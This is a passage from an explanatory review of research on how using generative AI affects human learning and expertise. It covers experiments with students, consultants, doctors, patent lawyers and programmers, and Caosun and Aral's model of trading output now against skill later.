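| Use of AI | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay with AI | Essay without AI, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
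| As a tutor and a writer | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| As a writer | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later, so the first essays were a poor guide to who had learned most. This group had only seven students, so their negative scores could easily be due to chance, although the drop in the quality of their essays is statistically significant. Students who used AI both as a tutor and as a writer lost about half of their lead on the test within a week, but were still about as far ahead as those who used it only as a tutor. This fits the result for the two developers who questioned the AI's code, but these students, like the developers, chose how to use the AI.

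Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model in which a student divides effort between research and writing. Both add to the student's knowledge, and a student who knows more writes a better essay. Using AI as a tutor makes each minute of research more productive. But if AI writes the essay, the student's own effort no longer improves it, so a student who cares mainly about the essay has less reason to research or write. AI access raises average learning if the gains from tutoring exceed the losses from delegation.

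The fixed study time may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The students spent about 33 minutes learning, with or without AI, so they could use any time that AI saved them on writing to read. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as possible, so any time that AI saved them reduced the time they spent on Trio.

How much someone learns is how fast they learn multiplied by how long they spend learning. Suppose Ruth gains 2 points of forecasting skill a minute without AI and 2.5 with it. In 30 minutes she gains 60 points without AI and 75 with it. But if AI lets her stop after 20 minutes, she gains only 50. She has to spend at least 24 minutes with AI to gain the 60 points she would have gained without it.

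Contractor and Reyes measured the change in the rate of learning. They warn against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning overall, because students normally decide how long to study. They cite research on Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as classmates without it got the same scores.

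Time can't be the whole explanation, though. The developers with AI spent nearly as long on the tasks as those without it, and those who learned least spent longest. The rewards also differed, since the students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, while the developers got $150 whatever they scored on the quiz. The skills differed too. AI can explain why carbon capture is expensive, but people may have to practice fixing errors themselves to get good at it. Repeating the Trio experiment with a fixed time of 35 minutes and a bonus for quiz scores would help separate these explanations.

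### Doing work beyond one's training

AI can also let people do a new kind of work well without learning it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report an experiment in which 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group started a set of data-science tasks. Most had little or no coding experience. A random half received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and training in how to use it. The rest learned to use Google and programming websites. Consultants had 90 minutes for each of two tasks. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with them but could not solve them alone.

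The results below cover the 487 consultants who handed in both tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, compares them with 44 of the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI.

| Task | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean and analyse data | 63 | 14 |
| Understanding statistics | 32 | 12 |
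| Predicting football results | 43 | 26 |

This supports Autor's idea that AI can help more people do expert work. But when everyone then answered five technical questions without AI, the consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

The consultants with ChatGPT did no worse on the questions either, whereas the developers with AI scored well below those without it. Perhaps the consultants without ChatGPT also learned little, because the coding was so far beyond them that they had few successes to learn from. In that case, the consultants lost little learning by using AI. A test of five questions could also miss a small difference between the groups. The earlier version concluded that workers retain "little to no knowledge". The current version says only that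 there is no evidence of lasting knowledge, which is closer to what the test can show.

The consultants who had used ChatGPT on hard tasks became more overconfident in it instead of learning what it can and can't do. They rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other consultants did on each of four problems that it could not solve. The mistake is understandable, because they had just seen it help with difficult work, but it could make them worse at deciding when to check its answers.

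### Designs that make people try first

If getting answers too easily prevents learning, an AI tool that holds them back should do less harm. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand high-school students, who were in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group practised maths with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4. Another used a version with guardrails, which gave hints based on teachers' advice instead of simply giving answers. The third group practised without AI.

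| | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Grades later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Assistant with guardrails | 127% higher | Most of the loss avoided |

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with the ordinary assistant copied even its wrong answers. Students also misjudged how much they had learned.

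The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly cautions that this does not show a gain in learning. Students with the hints more than doubled their practice grades, but there is no evidence that they did better than students without AI once they had to work alone. A manager who judged Owen's progress by the forecasts he makes with AI could also misjudge what he has learned.

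More recent evidence suggests that well-designed AI tools can improve learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build AI tools for their own courses, which had about 7,200 students, and randomly chose which classes got the tools first. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, but there were too few classes to tell which designs worked. Instructors who had just built a tool may also have taught with more energy, which could account for some of the gain.

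Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, that randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool more actively. In four, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the fifth, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Telling Owen to think for himself may therefore help less than giving him a tool that prompts him to enter his own forecast first.

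Another option is to give people the answer but deduct points for it. Wu and colleagues had 124 people arrange six objects in the right order using five clues. A solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle part of the experiment, some people could click for help from a simulated AI that was always right. Each click revealed the correct place of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

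| Help in the middle part | Average requests | Rise in correct objects per minute, first part to last |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95 |
| Expensive (0.18 points) | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap (0.1 points) | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The pattern is what we would expect if easy help hinders learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests and the gap in improvement between cheap help and no help are significant only at the 10% level, a threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten. The difference in speed is clearer. In the last part, when nobody had help, people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had any. The two groups were about equally accurate.

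Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before asking for help. If someone thinks alone for 60 seconds, asks for help and finishes 40 seconds later, the share is 60%. People with a higher share improved more, even after the researchers accounted for initial ability, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. This suggests that how often someone uses AI is a poor guide to how much they learn. Ruth could consult AI ten times a day and still learn to forecast if she works on each problem first. But the researchers didn't assign people to wait, so those who waited longer may already have been better learners.

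### Giving up sooner

Learning a skill usually involves failing at it for a while, so AI could also slow learning by making people less willing to persist. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some people solved problems with a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

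| Final problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach 3 by copying its answers, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second and largest experiment, they excluded people based on a test everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI reduces unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people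 give up.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. People who had access to the AI but chose not to use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, although both groups worked alone. That difference probably comes from who the non-users were, or from chance. Either could also explain much of the gap between hints and answers, so that gap may add little to the evidence for using AI as a tutor.

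These adults had also learned fractions years earlier, so the results may reflect motivation and being out of practice more than learning a new skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and the effect might have worn off by the next day. One of their explanations is that AI changes how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels slow. If so, Owen might give up on his first unaided forecast after ten minutes, when someone who had never used AI would consider an hour normal.

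### From students to workers

A student's essay serves mainly to help the student learn, so a teacher can hold back an answer without affecting anyone else. But Owen's managers need his forecast, and a tool that gave him only hints could make him miss the deadline. He could probably get the answer from another chatbot anyway. Companies could more easily use such tools in training, for example by having new analysts forecast a past year's costs, since the right answer is known and nobody is waiting for it.

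Many workplaces probably resemble the experiment with developers more than the one with students. Workers often have to finish quickly, and managers reward them for the finished work. To get the students' results, a company would have to let workers spend some of the time AI saves on understanding the work, and give them a reason to do so.

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, whereas workers may do the same task for years. Someone who learns little from one AI-written forecast may learn more from fifty. The customer support workers who seemed to keep some of their speed during outages had used their assistant for months, and they had to run each conversation themselves. Contractor and Reyes cite another experiment in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. Learning with AI therefore doesn't always leave new workers worse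 off, though none of this shows that they would learn from work they hand over completely.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the AI in their experiment did, because agents require less from the user. The developers in the experiment still had to decide what to ask and put the code in the right place. The experiment did not test agents, and an agent could be set up to explain its work or leave some steps to the learner.

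Owen could write down his own estimate and reasons before he opens the AI's forecast, then ask why the two differ. If he has no time for this before the deadline, he could send the AI's forecast on Friday and try to rebuild it himself on Monday. The evidence for trying first is better than the evidence for studying the answer afterwards, which comes largely from two developers and 20 students who chose to work that way. Either way, he should occasionally make a forecast without AI, because neither he nor his manager can tell from the forecasts he makes with it how much he has learned.

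## Whether experienced workers lose or gain skill

Ruth and Owen had never made a forecast before, so AI could stop them learning how, but they had no forecasting skill to lose. Experienced workers do have skill to lose, but they may also have more to gain, because they know enough to recognise when the AI has done something better than they would have.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it wrongly

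Workers who stop practising a skill may lose it. Those who rely on AI from the start may never acquire the skill, as seems to have happened to the consultants Wiles and colleagues studied. Others may learn from the AI but also pick up its mistakes.

Suppose three analysts each explain 100 budget overruns without AI in January, use AI all year, and repeat the test in December. Exchange rates caused 20 of the overruns, but the AI always attributes those 20 to suppliers.

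| | Correct in January | Correct in December | Exchange-rate cases, January | Exchange-rate cases, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the skill | 80 | 70 | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Never acquires it | 40 | 41 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Learns it wrongly | 40 | 60 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The third analyst improves most overall, so a manager who looked only at total scores would miss the problem.

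Some evidence suggests that people can learn errors from AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI during training made more accurate diagnoses afterwards, even without it. But their errors overlapped more than those of novices who had AI only while making diagnoses. They may have picked up the AI's blind spots, and if so, a second opinion from someone who trained on the same AI would be less useful.

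### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and co-authors reported on specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Scientific American, the doctors received an AI system that flagged adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, as they appeared on the screen. Because the doctors had the system only on some days, the researchers could compare procedures done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

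The share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, which would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000. Doctors this experienced were probably no longer improving much, so if the two groups of patients were similar, the fall would suggest a loss of skill and not just slower learning.

The main objection is that the two groups of patients differed, as Margondai and colleagues note, in characteristics that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Suppose doctors find them in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. The share of older patients would then have to drop from about 54% to 30% to explain the whole fall in detection. A smaller drop could explain part of it.

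The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of their searching for adenomas. If a busier schedule made them hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Only 19 doctors took part, so a few who performed unusually badly that spring could have influenced the result.

Critics also point out that two other measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. The adenoma count is the stronger reason for doubt, since doctors who had become worse at spotting adenomas should find fewer. Advanced growths are rarer and probably easier to see, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline in their detection. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI did not improve detection. That makes it harder to see why doctors would come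 to depend on it, although people can rely on a tool that doesn't help them.

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may still have known what an adenoma looks like. They may have become used to an alert showing them where to look, and searched less carefully on days without one. A study of pilots cited by Margondai and colleagues supports this possibility. It found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. A hospital could test the explanation by removing the AI for several weeks, because habits of attention might recover within days, whereas a lost skill should take longer to relearn.

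### An experiment with patent lawyers

Random assignment avoids the problem of differences between patients or, in other professions, between cases. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) used it in a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, reported in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* A patent's claims define what it protects, so a badly chosen word can weaken that protection. Lawyers take years to learn to write claims that hold up in court.

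*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes the design. Google invited 24 law firms that regularly draft its patents, and 11 took part. Within each firm, the researchers gave an AI tool to about two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random (90 of the 133 participants overall). The other 43 worked without a generative AI writing tool until the experiment ended.

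The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased product from Google Labs. It could rewrite a selected sentence, add text that fitted the context, or search a document for inconsistencies using rules the user set. Its chat criticised the draft from the point of view of an editor, an expert or a reader. A lawyer could therefore use it the way Owen uses AI, the way Ruth does, or both.

The lawyers drafted a patent for an invented product after about 10 days and a harder one after about 90. On day 90, everyone also reviewed an error-filled draft without AI, correcting it and commenting on its strengths and weaknesses. For example, a reviewer should notice words like "must" and "essential", which can narrow a patent unnecessarily. Two lawyers from a separate firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations.

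| Task | AI group could use AI | Lawyers who finished (without access / with access) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, day 10 | Yes | 35 / 70 | +0.34 |
| Draft, day 90 | Yes | 31 / 67 | +0.38 |
| Review, day 90 | No | 29 / 62 | Seniors +0.45, juniors no average gain |

The researchers compare the gain of 0.34 to moving up about 10 places in a ranking of 100 lawyers working without AI. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors in the drafts. In the review, however, seniors who had used AI did better on average than seniors who had not, while juniors who had used AI did no better on average than other juniors. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the researchers, adds that juniors who had used AI had both more strong scores and more weak ones.

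The seniors' result is evidence that experienced people who use AI regularly don't always lose skill. But it concerns reviewing, and the tool mainly helped with drafting. The lawyers with AI never had to write a patent without it, so they could have become better at reviewing and worse at drafting. That would suit a partner who mostly reviews, but not a lawyer who still has to draft from scratch.

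### Why seniors might learn more

Autor's explanation is that seniors already had the mental models they needed to learn from the tool. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". If the AI suggests calling a part of the invention "essential", a senior lawyer sees the danger, deletes the word and gets some practice at spotting such mistakes. If the AI points out a real gap in the claims, the senior understands why the gap matters. A junior may accept both suggestions without learning why one was bad and the other good.

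According to Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, the researchers interpret the juniors' split scores as a sign that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others, which would fit this account. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that followed 20 professionals, describes behaviour that could cause such a split. Experts more often divided up the task, directed the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied, delegated and checked only the surface. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so a junior with a deadline had a reason to avoid them.

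The difference between seniors and juniors could also be due to chance. Only 24 juniors completed the review, 17 who had worked with AI and 7 who had worked without it. If juniors' scores vary about as much as those of all the lawyers without AI, which is hard to judge from seven people, the margin of error for comparing the two groups is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The juniors could therefore have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. By the same rough calculation, the margin for the seniors is about 0.5, slightly larger than their estimated gain. A statistical model that accounts for differences between firms and lawyers can be more precise, but it would still rely on the same 24 juniors.

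The review may also have been a poor test of what juniors learned. It resembled work that senior lawyers usually do, so juniors may have needed more than three months to improve at it, with or without AI. They might have improved at writing a simple claim, but nobody tested them on that without AI.

The seniors could have done better without improving their general judgment. The draft they reviewed was AI-generated, and the lawyers with InFlow had spent three months reading AI writing, so they may have learned to recognise its typical mistakes. This skill is useful but might not help them review a colleague's draft. These lawyers had also received training materials on patent drafting with AI, including a library of prompts, and may have learned from these instead of from the tool.

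Time is another possible explanation. On day 90 the lawyers had four hours in total for the draft and the review. Those who finished the draft faster with AI could have had more time or energy left for the review. Juniors may have had extra time too, but lacked the knowledge to use it well. Researchers could rule this out by holding the review on a separate day. They could also have the lawyers review a draft written by a person, to test whether they had only learned to spot AI's mistakes.

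The original plan might have settled some of these questions. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), registered in May 2025, describes an experiment with up to 350 participants, in which lawyers would review two drafts near the start and again after three months. The early review would have shown how good each lawyer was before much exposure to AI. About a third of the lawyers in each group also did not complete the final review. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

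Google funded and ran the study, and Autor's six co-authors worked there. An outside firm graded the work blind, so Google's involvement is unlikely to have biased the scores. It could still have affected the choice of tasks or which results the researchers emphasised.

### Experience or the design of the tool

In their second experiment, He and colleagues found that medical novices who had AI for earlier diagnoses were more accurate in later ones without it. These novices had little foundation, although Autor's explanation implies that people need one before they can learn from AI. He and colleagues argue that AI can help novices by showing them which features of a scan go with which diagnosis, something they would otherwise find hard to discover.

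Much of the difference may come from the kind of AI used. The AI for scans gave the novices a probability of cancer, and they still had to make the diagnosis. InFlow could write the text itself, so a junior lawyer could hand in a better draft without working out why it was better. This suggests juniors might learn more from a tool that marks a risky word and explains the risk than from one that replaces the word. But reading a scan is also a narrower skill than drafting a patent, and may be easier to learn from examples.

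Yao's data on competitive programmers fit the idea that strong and weak learners use AI differently. Yao followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some qualified for in-person competitions that ban AI. Yao could not see who used AI, and so looked for signs of it in the programmers' practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

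Among programmers who had not qualified for the in-person competitions, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. A one standard deviation increase in these signs was associated with about 6% less improvement. Programmers who had qualified showed no clear slowdown. Among those who took up programming after AI tools appeared and reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with slightly better team scores without AI, though this could be due to chance. Some of the apparent AI use among the best programmers may simply be skill, because programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they get better.

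Experienced workers can still delegate carelessly. Yao also cites a study in which recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving. InFlow was still in development, so the lawyers probably had plenty to correct. If a later version rarely made mistakes, senior lawyers might stop reading its drafts closely and lose the practice that seems to have helped them.

### Workers' own accounts

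Some studies have asked experienced workers whether their skills are fading. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, Ehsan and co-authors described "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgment hidden by the early benefits of AI. In a 2026 survey of writing professionals, collaboration with AI was associated with higher productivity and satisfaction but poorer skill maintenance. We would expect this combination if people enjoy handing over work that used to keep them in practice.

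These accounts are weaker evidence than a test done without AI. People in the Penn State experiment became less confident about writing alone after copying AI text for a few minutes, which is far too short a time to lose a skill. A specialist who feels rusty may likewise be comparing themselves with a very good AI, while other specialists may lose skill without noticing.

People may report what they do more accurately than how skilled they are. Margondai and colleagues describe a survey of 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. That may be sensible if the AI is reliable, but they would still get less practice at thinking critically about such work.

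Interviews can show where to test workers' skills. If several cancer specialists say they no longer form their own view before seeing the AI's, a hospital can give them old cases without AI and compare their answers with what the patients turned out to have.

### Whether a lost skill matters if the AI is always there

Few people regret that accountants have become slower at long division. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, although many teachers had feared they would do harm.

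Calculators are only partly comparable to AI, because a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves people to decide what to calculate, while generative AI can also choose the method and write the conclusion. Yao argues that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not where it is absent or performs worst. In most offices, lost access is probably a smaller problem than poor performance, since Owen can usually wait an hour for the AI to come back. A surgeon or a pilot may not be able to wait that long.

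Some critics worry more about future experts than current ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* agrees with Autor that high-level judgment remains essential, but argues that people develop it by struggling with the routine work that AI is taking over. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly asks what happens when a whole generation loses the conditions for building expertise. The patent experiment gives this concern some support, since the seniors who seemed to gain had learned their profession before they had the tool. But the result for juniors is too uncertain to show that AI will prevent them from becoming experts.

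The law can also require people to keep a skill. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that lawyers who use AI must still check the accuracy of what they submit to the US patent office. A patent can read well and still be too narrow for the client.

Checking work takes only some of the skills needed to produce it. A lawyer can probably review a claim without being able to write one quickly, but has to know what the words will mean in court. Checkers also need their own view, because without one they can't notice that they disagree with the AI. Yao cites a study in which doctors thought more critically when an AI disagreed with their assessment than when it agreed.

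Expertise alone is not enough, however. In another study that Yao cites, both experienced radiologists and novices made more wrong diagnoses when an AI gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. Often they had failed to monitor their own reasoning or the AI's reliability. So checkers also need to know when to doubt an answer, and AI may make that harder. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people suspended judgment 35% of the time without AI but only 1% of the time with it, although its advice was almost always wrong. Rewards for accuracy made people with AI suspend judgment more often, but still far less often than people without it.

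Trusting the AI was a mistake in that experiment. At work, following it may be sensible in each case because it is usually right. But as *The Capability Transfer* points out, people who always follow it lose the practice that builds expertise. To prevent this, a company would have to set aside some cases for practice and accept that these will take longer, because just telling people to be more careful wouldn't be enough.

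How much a lost skill matters also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an AI finds 900 of 1,000 adenomas and a doctor finds 70% of the 100 it misses, so 30 go undetected. If the doctor's skill fades and the 70% falls to 55%, 45 go undetected, even with the AI on the whole time. With an AI that finds 990, the same loss of skill would add only one or two missed adenomas, provided the doctor was still looking.

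Owen could probably let his writing get worse without much harm, since the AI writes well and he would notice a clumsy sentence. He has more reason to keep explaining some of the overruns himself, because a wrong explanation can be as well written as a right one.

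## Trading output now against skill later

If Owen keeps explaining some overruns himself, he will finish fewer reports this year, but he may be a better analyst in ten years. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, even a worker who knows exactly how AI will affect their skill may use it so much that they eventually produce less than they did before adopting it.

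### Output and skill in the model

A worker's output is

(1 − u)S + (a + bS − gu)u

where u is the share of the work that goes to AI, between 0 and 1, and S is the worker's skill, measured as output without AI. The first term is the worker's own contribution. The second is the AI's, which includes a gain that needs no skill (a) and a gain that grows with skill (b). The letter g stands for diminishing returns, because people hand over the easiest work first.

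A worker's skill gradually approaches their maximum skill multiplied by (1 − u), where u is the share of their work they hand over to AI. Someone who hands over half of their work therefore ends up with half of their maximum skill.

The values of a and b depend on both the AI and how people use it. When consultants use AI to draft reports from a template, a is high and b is low, because a senior partner gets only slightly better results than a new associate. The reverse is true when they use it to advise a client on strategy, because AI is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it.

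An extra unit of skill adds 1 − u + bu to output. If b is above 1, this is more than it would add without AI, so AI complements skill. If b is below 1, it adds less, so AI substitutes for skill. Xu and colleagues define automation as AI that works equally well whoever uses it, which corresponds to b = 0.

The model describes augmentation and substitution within a single interaction less well, because it treats all AI use as replacing work the person would otherwise practise. Ruth does each task herself, so her u should be close to 0 even if she consults AI all day. The "augmentation" in the paper's title covers any u between 0 and 1, including the u of a worker who hands every second report entirely to AI.

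### Two cases

Suppose Owen has reached his maximum skill of 1, and b and g are both 1. His learning rate is 0.3, so his skill moves halfway to a new level in about 2.3 years. His discount rate is 0.1, so he values output a year from now about a tenth less than output today.

With b = 1, AI adds au − u² to his output whatever his skill is. Handing over slightly more work adds a − 2u per unit now, but costs him one unit of skill per unit in the long run. Because the loss arrives slowly and he discounts the future, he counts it at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75% of its full size. He does best to hand over work until a − 2u = 0.75, which gives

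u = (a − 0.75)/2

| | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share of AI use | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Output at first | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.875 | 0.625 |

With a = 1, Owen's output rises by 11% and then declines, falling below its old level after about seven years. He still prefers to use AI because the gains come early and he gives later years less weight. Over his whole career, his discounted gain is equivalent to about eight weeks' work. If he weighted every year equally, later losses would cancel the early gains after about 27 years, and a 40-year career would end with a net loss.

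With a = 1.5, his output stays permanently above its old level, but he loses more than a third of his skill. Using AI this way is adaptive for his output but maladaptive for his performance without it.

In this example, AI isn't worth using if a is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1.25, Owen uses it and his output eventually falls below its old level. Above 1.25, he produces more in the long run. Above 2.75, he hands over everything and his skill falls to zero, but he still produces at least 1.75.

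Nobody knows which of these cases a real analyst is in. Caosun and Aral use entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting to illustrate a long-run loss, but they did not measure one. They have only a rough way to estimate b for an occupation and no way to estimate a.

### When someone else decides

Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when a worker's whole career, discounted at the worker's own rate, is worth less than it would have been without AI. Output can eventually fall without this happening. If Owen knows about the fall in advance and prefers the early gains, he is better off by his own standards. A worker who foresees the consequences and chooses freely can't end up in the trap, because they could have chosen not to use AI.

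It can happen if a short-sighted manager chooses how much AI Owen uses. In the table, a is still 1 and Owen's discount rate is still 0.1, but the manager's discount rate is higher.

| Who decides | Discount rate | Share of AI use | Output at first | Output in the long run | Owen's gain, in years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.98 | +0.16 |
| Manager | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0 |
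| Manager | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

A manager with a discount rate above 0.3 puts Owen in the trap. Caosun and Aral think a manager who expects to stay three years might have a rate of about 0.33. In their own example, with a = 0.8 and b = 1.3, such a manager chooses a share of 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. As a result, the worker's skill ends up 14% lower. This is overuse but not quite the trap, because the worker still ends up slightly better off than with no AI.

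The trap can also occur when manager and worker are equally patient, if skill has value outside the job. Owen's skill might help him find another employer, or he might simply like understanding the accounts. With a = 1, AI leaves him worse off if each unit of skill is worth more than a sixth as much to him outside the job as in it. Caosun and Aral suggest that a software engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to protect their skill than one in a company town. Many workers do seem to care about keeping their skills. In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI.

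By Caosun and Aral's own definition, the trap can occur even where long-run output rises, although they write that it occurs only where output falls. With a = 1.5, if Owen cared only about output, no manager, however impatient, would choose enough AI to make him worse off. But if his skill were worth more than half as much outside the job as in it, even a patient manager's choice would leave him worse off. A company whose output rose permanently could therefore still be harming its workers.

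Sometimes the worker, rather than the company, is impatient. Someone whose promotion depends on this quarter's output may use more AI than is good for their career or the company. Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay* describes a related conflict, in which workers pass on AI output unchecked because they don't bear the full consequences of errors. In that model, better AI can reduce a company's profits, because workers are more tempted to stop checking and the company must pay them more to keep checking.

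### Why novices and experts can diverge

When b is above 1, more skilled workers use more AI. Heavy use lowers their skill, so they then use less, which tends to even out differences between workers. When b is below 1, the least skilled workers use the most AI, lose skill and then use even more.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this with a maximum skill of 5, a = 2.5, b = 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1. If workers consider only today's output, their best share of AI use is 1.25 − 0.35S, limited to the range 0 to 1.

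| Skill now | Share of AI use | Level that skill moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |

Workers whose skill starts below 1.67 eventually lose all of it, while those who start above 1.67 reach their maximum. A small difference in starting skill, or a slightly more impatient manager, can change which outcome a worker reaches.

However, this example depends on workers or managers who largely ignore the future. Caosun and Aral list a discount rate of 0.1 for it, but at that rate a complete novice who never used AI would have a discounted total output of 25, compared with 15 for one who handed over everything. The example is therefore better evidence of the effects of short-sighted choices than of a split among people who plan ahead.

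### Testing the assumptions

Caosun and Aral's model assumes that all AI use displaces practice, and they accept that their results don't apply where AI use builds skill. Yao describes a precedent for displaced practice in robotic surgery, where the expert at the console did so much of the operation that trainees had less to do and the approved ways of learning stopped working. But Yao also cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so the players still had to find their own moves.

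The model also assumes that people learn nothing from the work they hand over. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes that they learn a little, though much less than from working alone. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report in *Coach not crutch* that AI can even improve writing skill while reducing effort.

The results would change if work with AI maintained even a fifth as much skill as work without it. With a = 1, Owen would raise his share of AI use from 0.125 to 0.2, and his long-run output would be 1 instead of 0.98. His skill would still fall, to 0.84, because he would use more AI. The prediction that unassisted performance falls is therefore more robust than the prediction that output falls.

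Workers may also keep some skill even when AI does everything. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), unused skill drifts towards a default level, which can be above zero.

The least realistic assumption is that AI doesn't improve. With a = 1, output takes about seven years to fall below its old level, and AI will probably improve in that time. If a rose above 1.25 before then, output would never fall below that level, but Owen would hand over more work and so lose more skill.

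Better AI can still lower output. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to make and build skill through that effort. In this model, AI can raise output at every level of skill but lower the average, because fewer people become skilled. For example, AI might raise a skilled worker's output from 10 to 11 and an unskilled worker's from 6 to 8. If the share of workers who are skilled falls from 80% to 30%, average output falls from 9.2 to 8.9.

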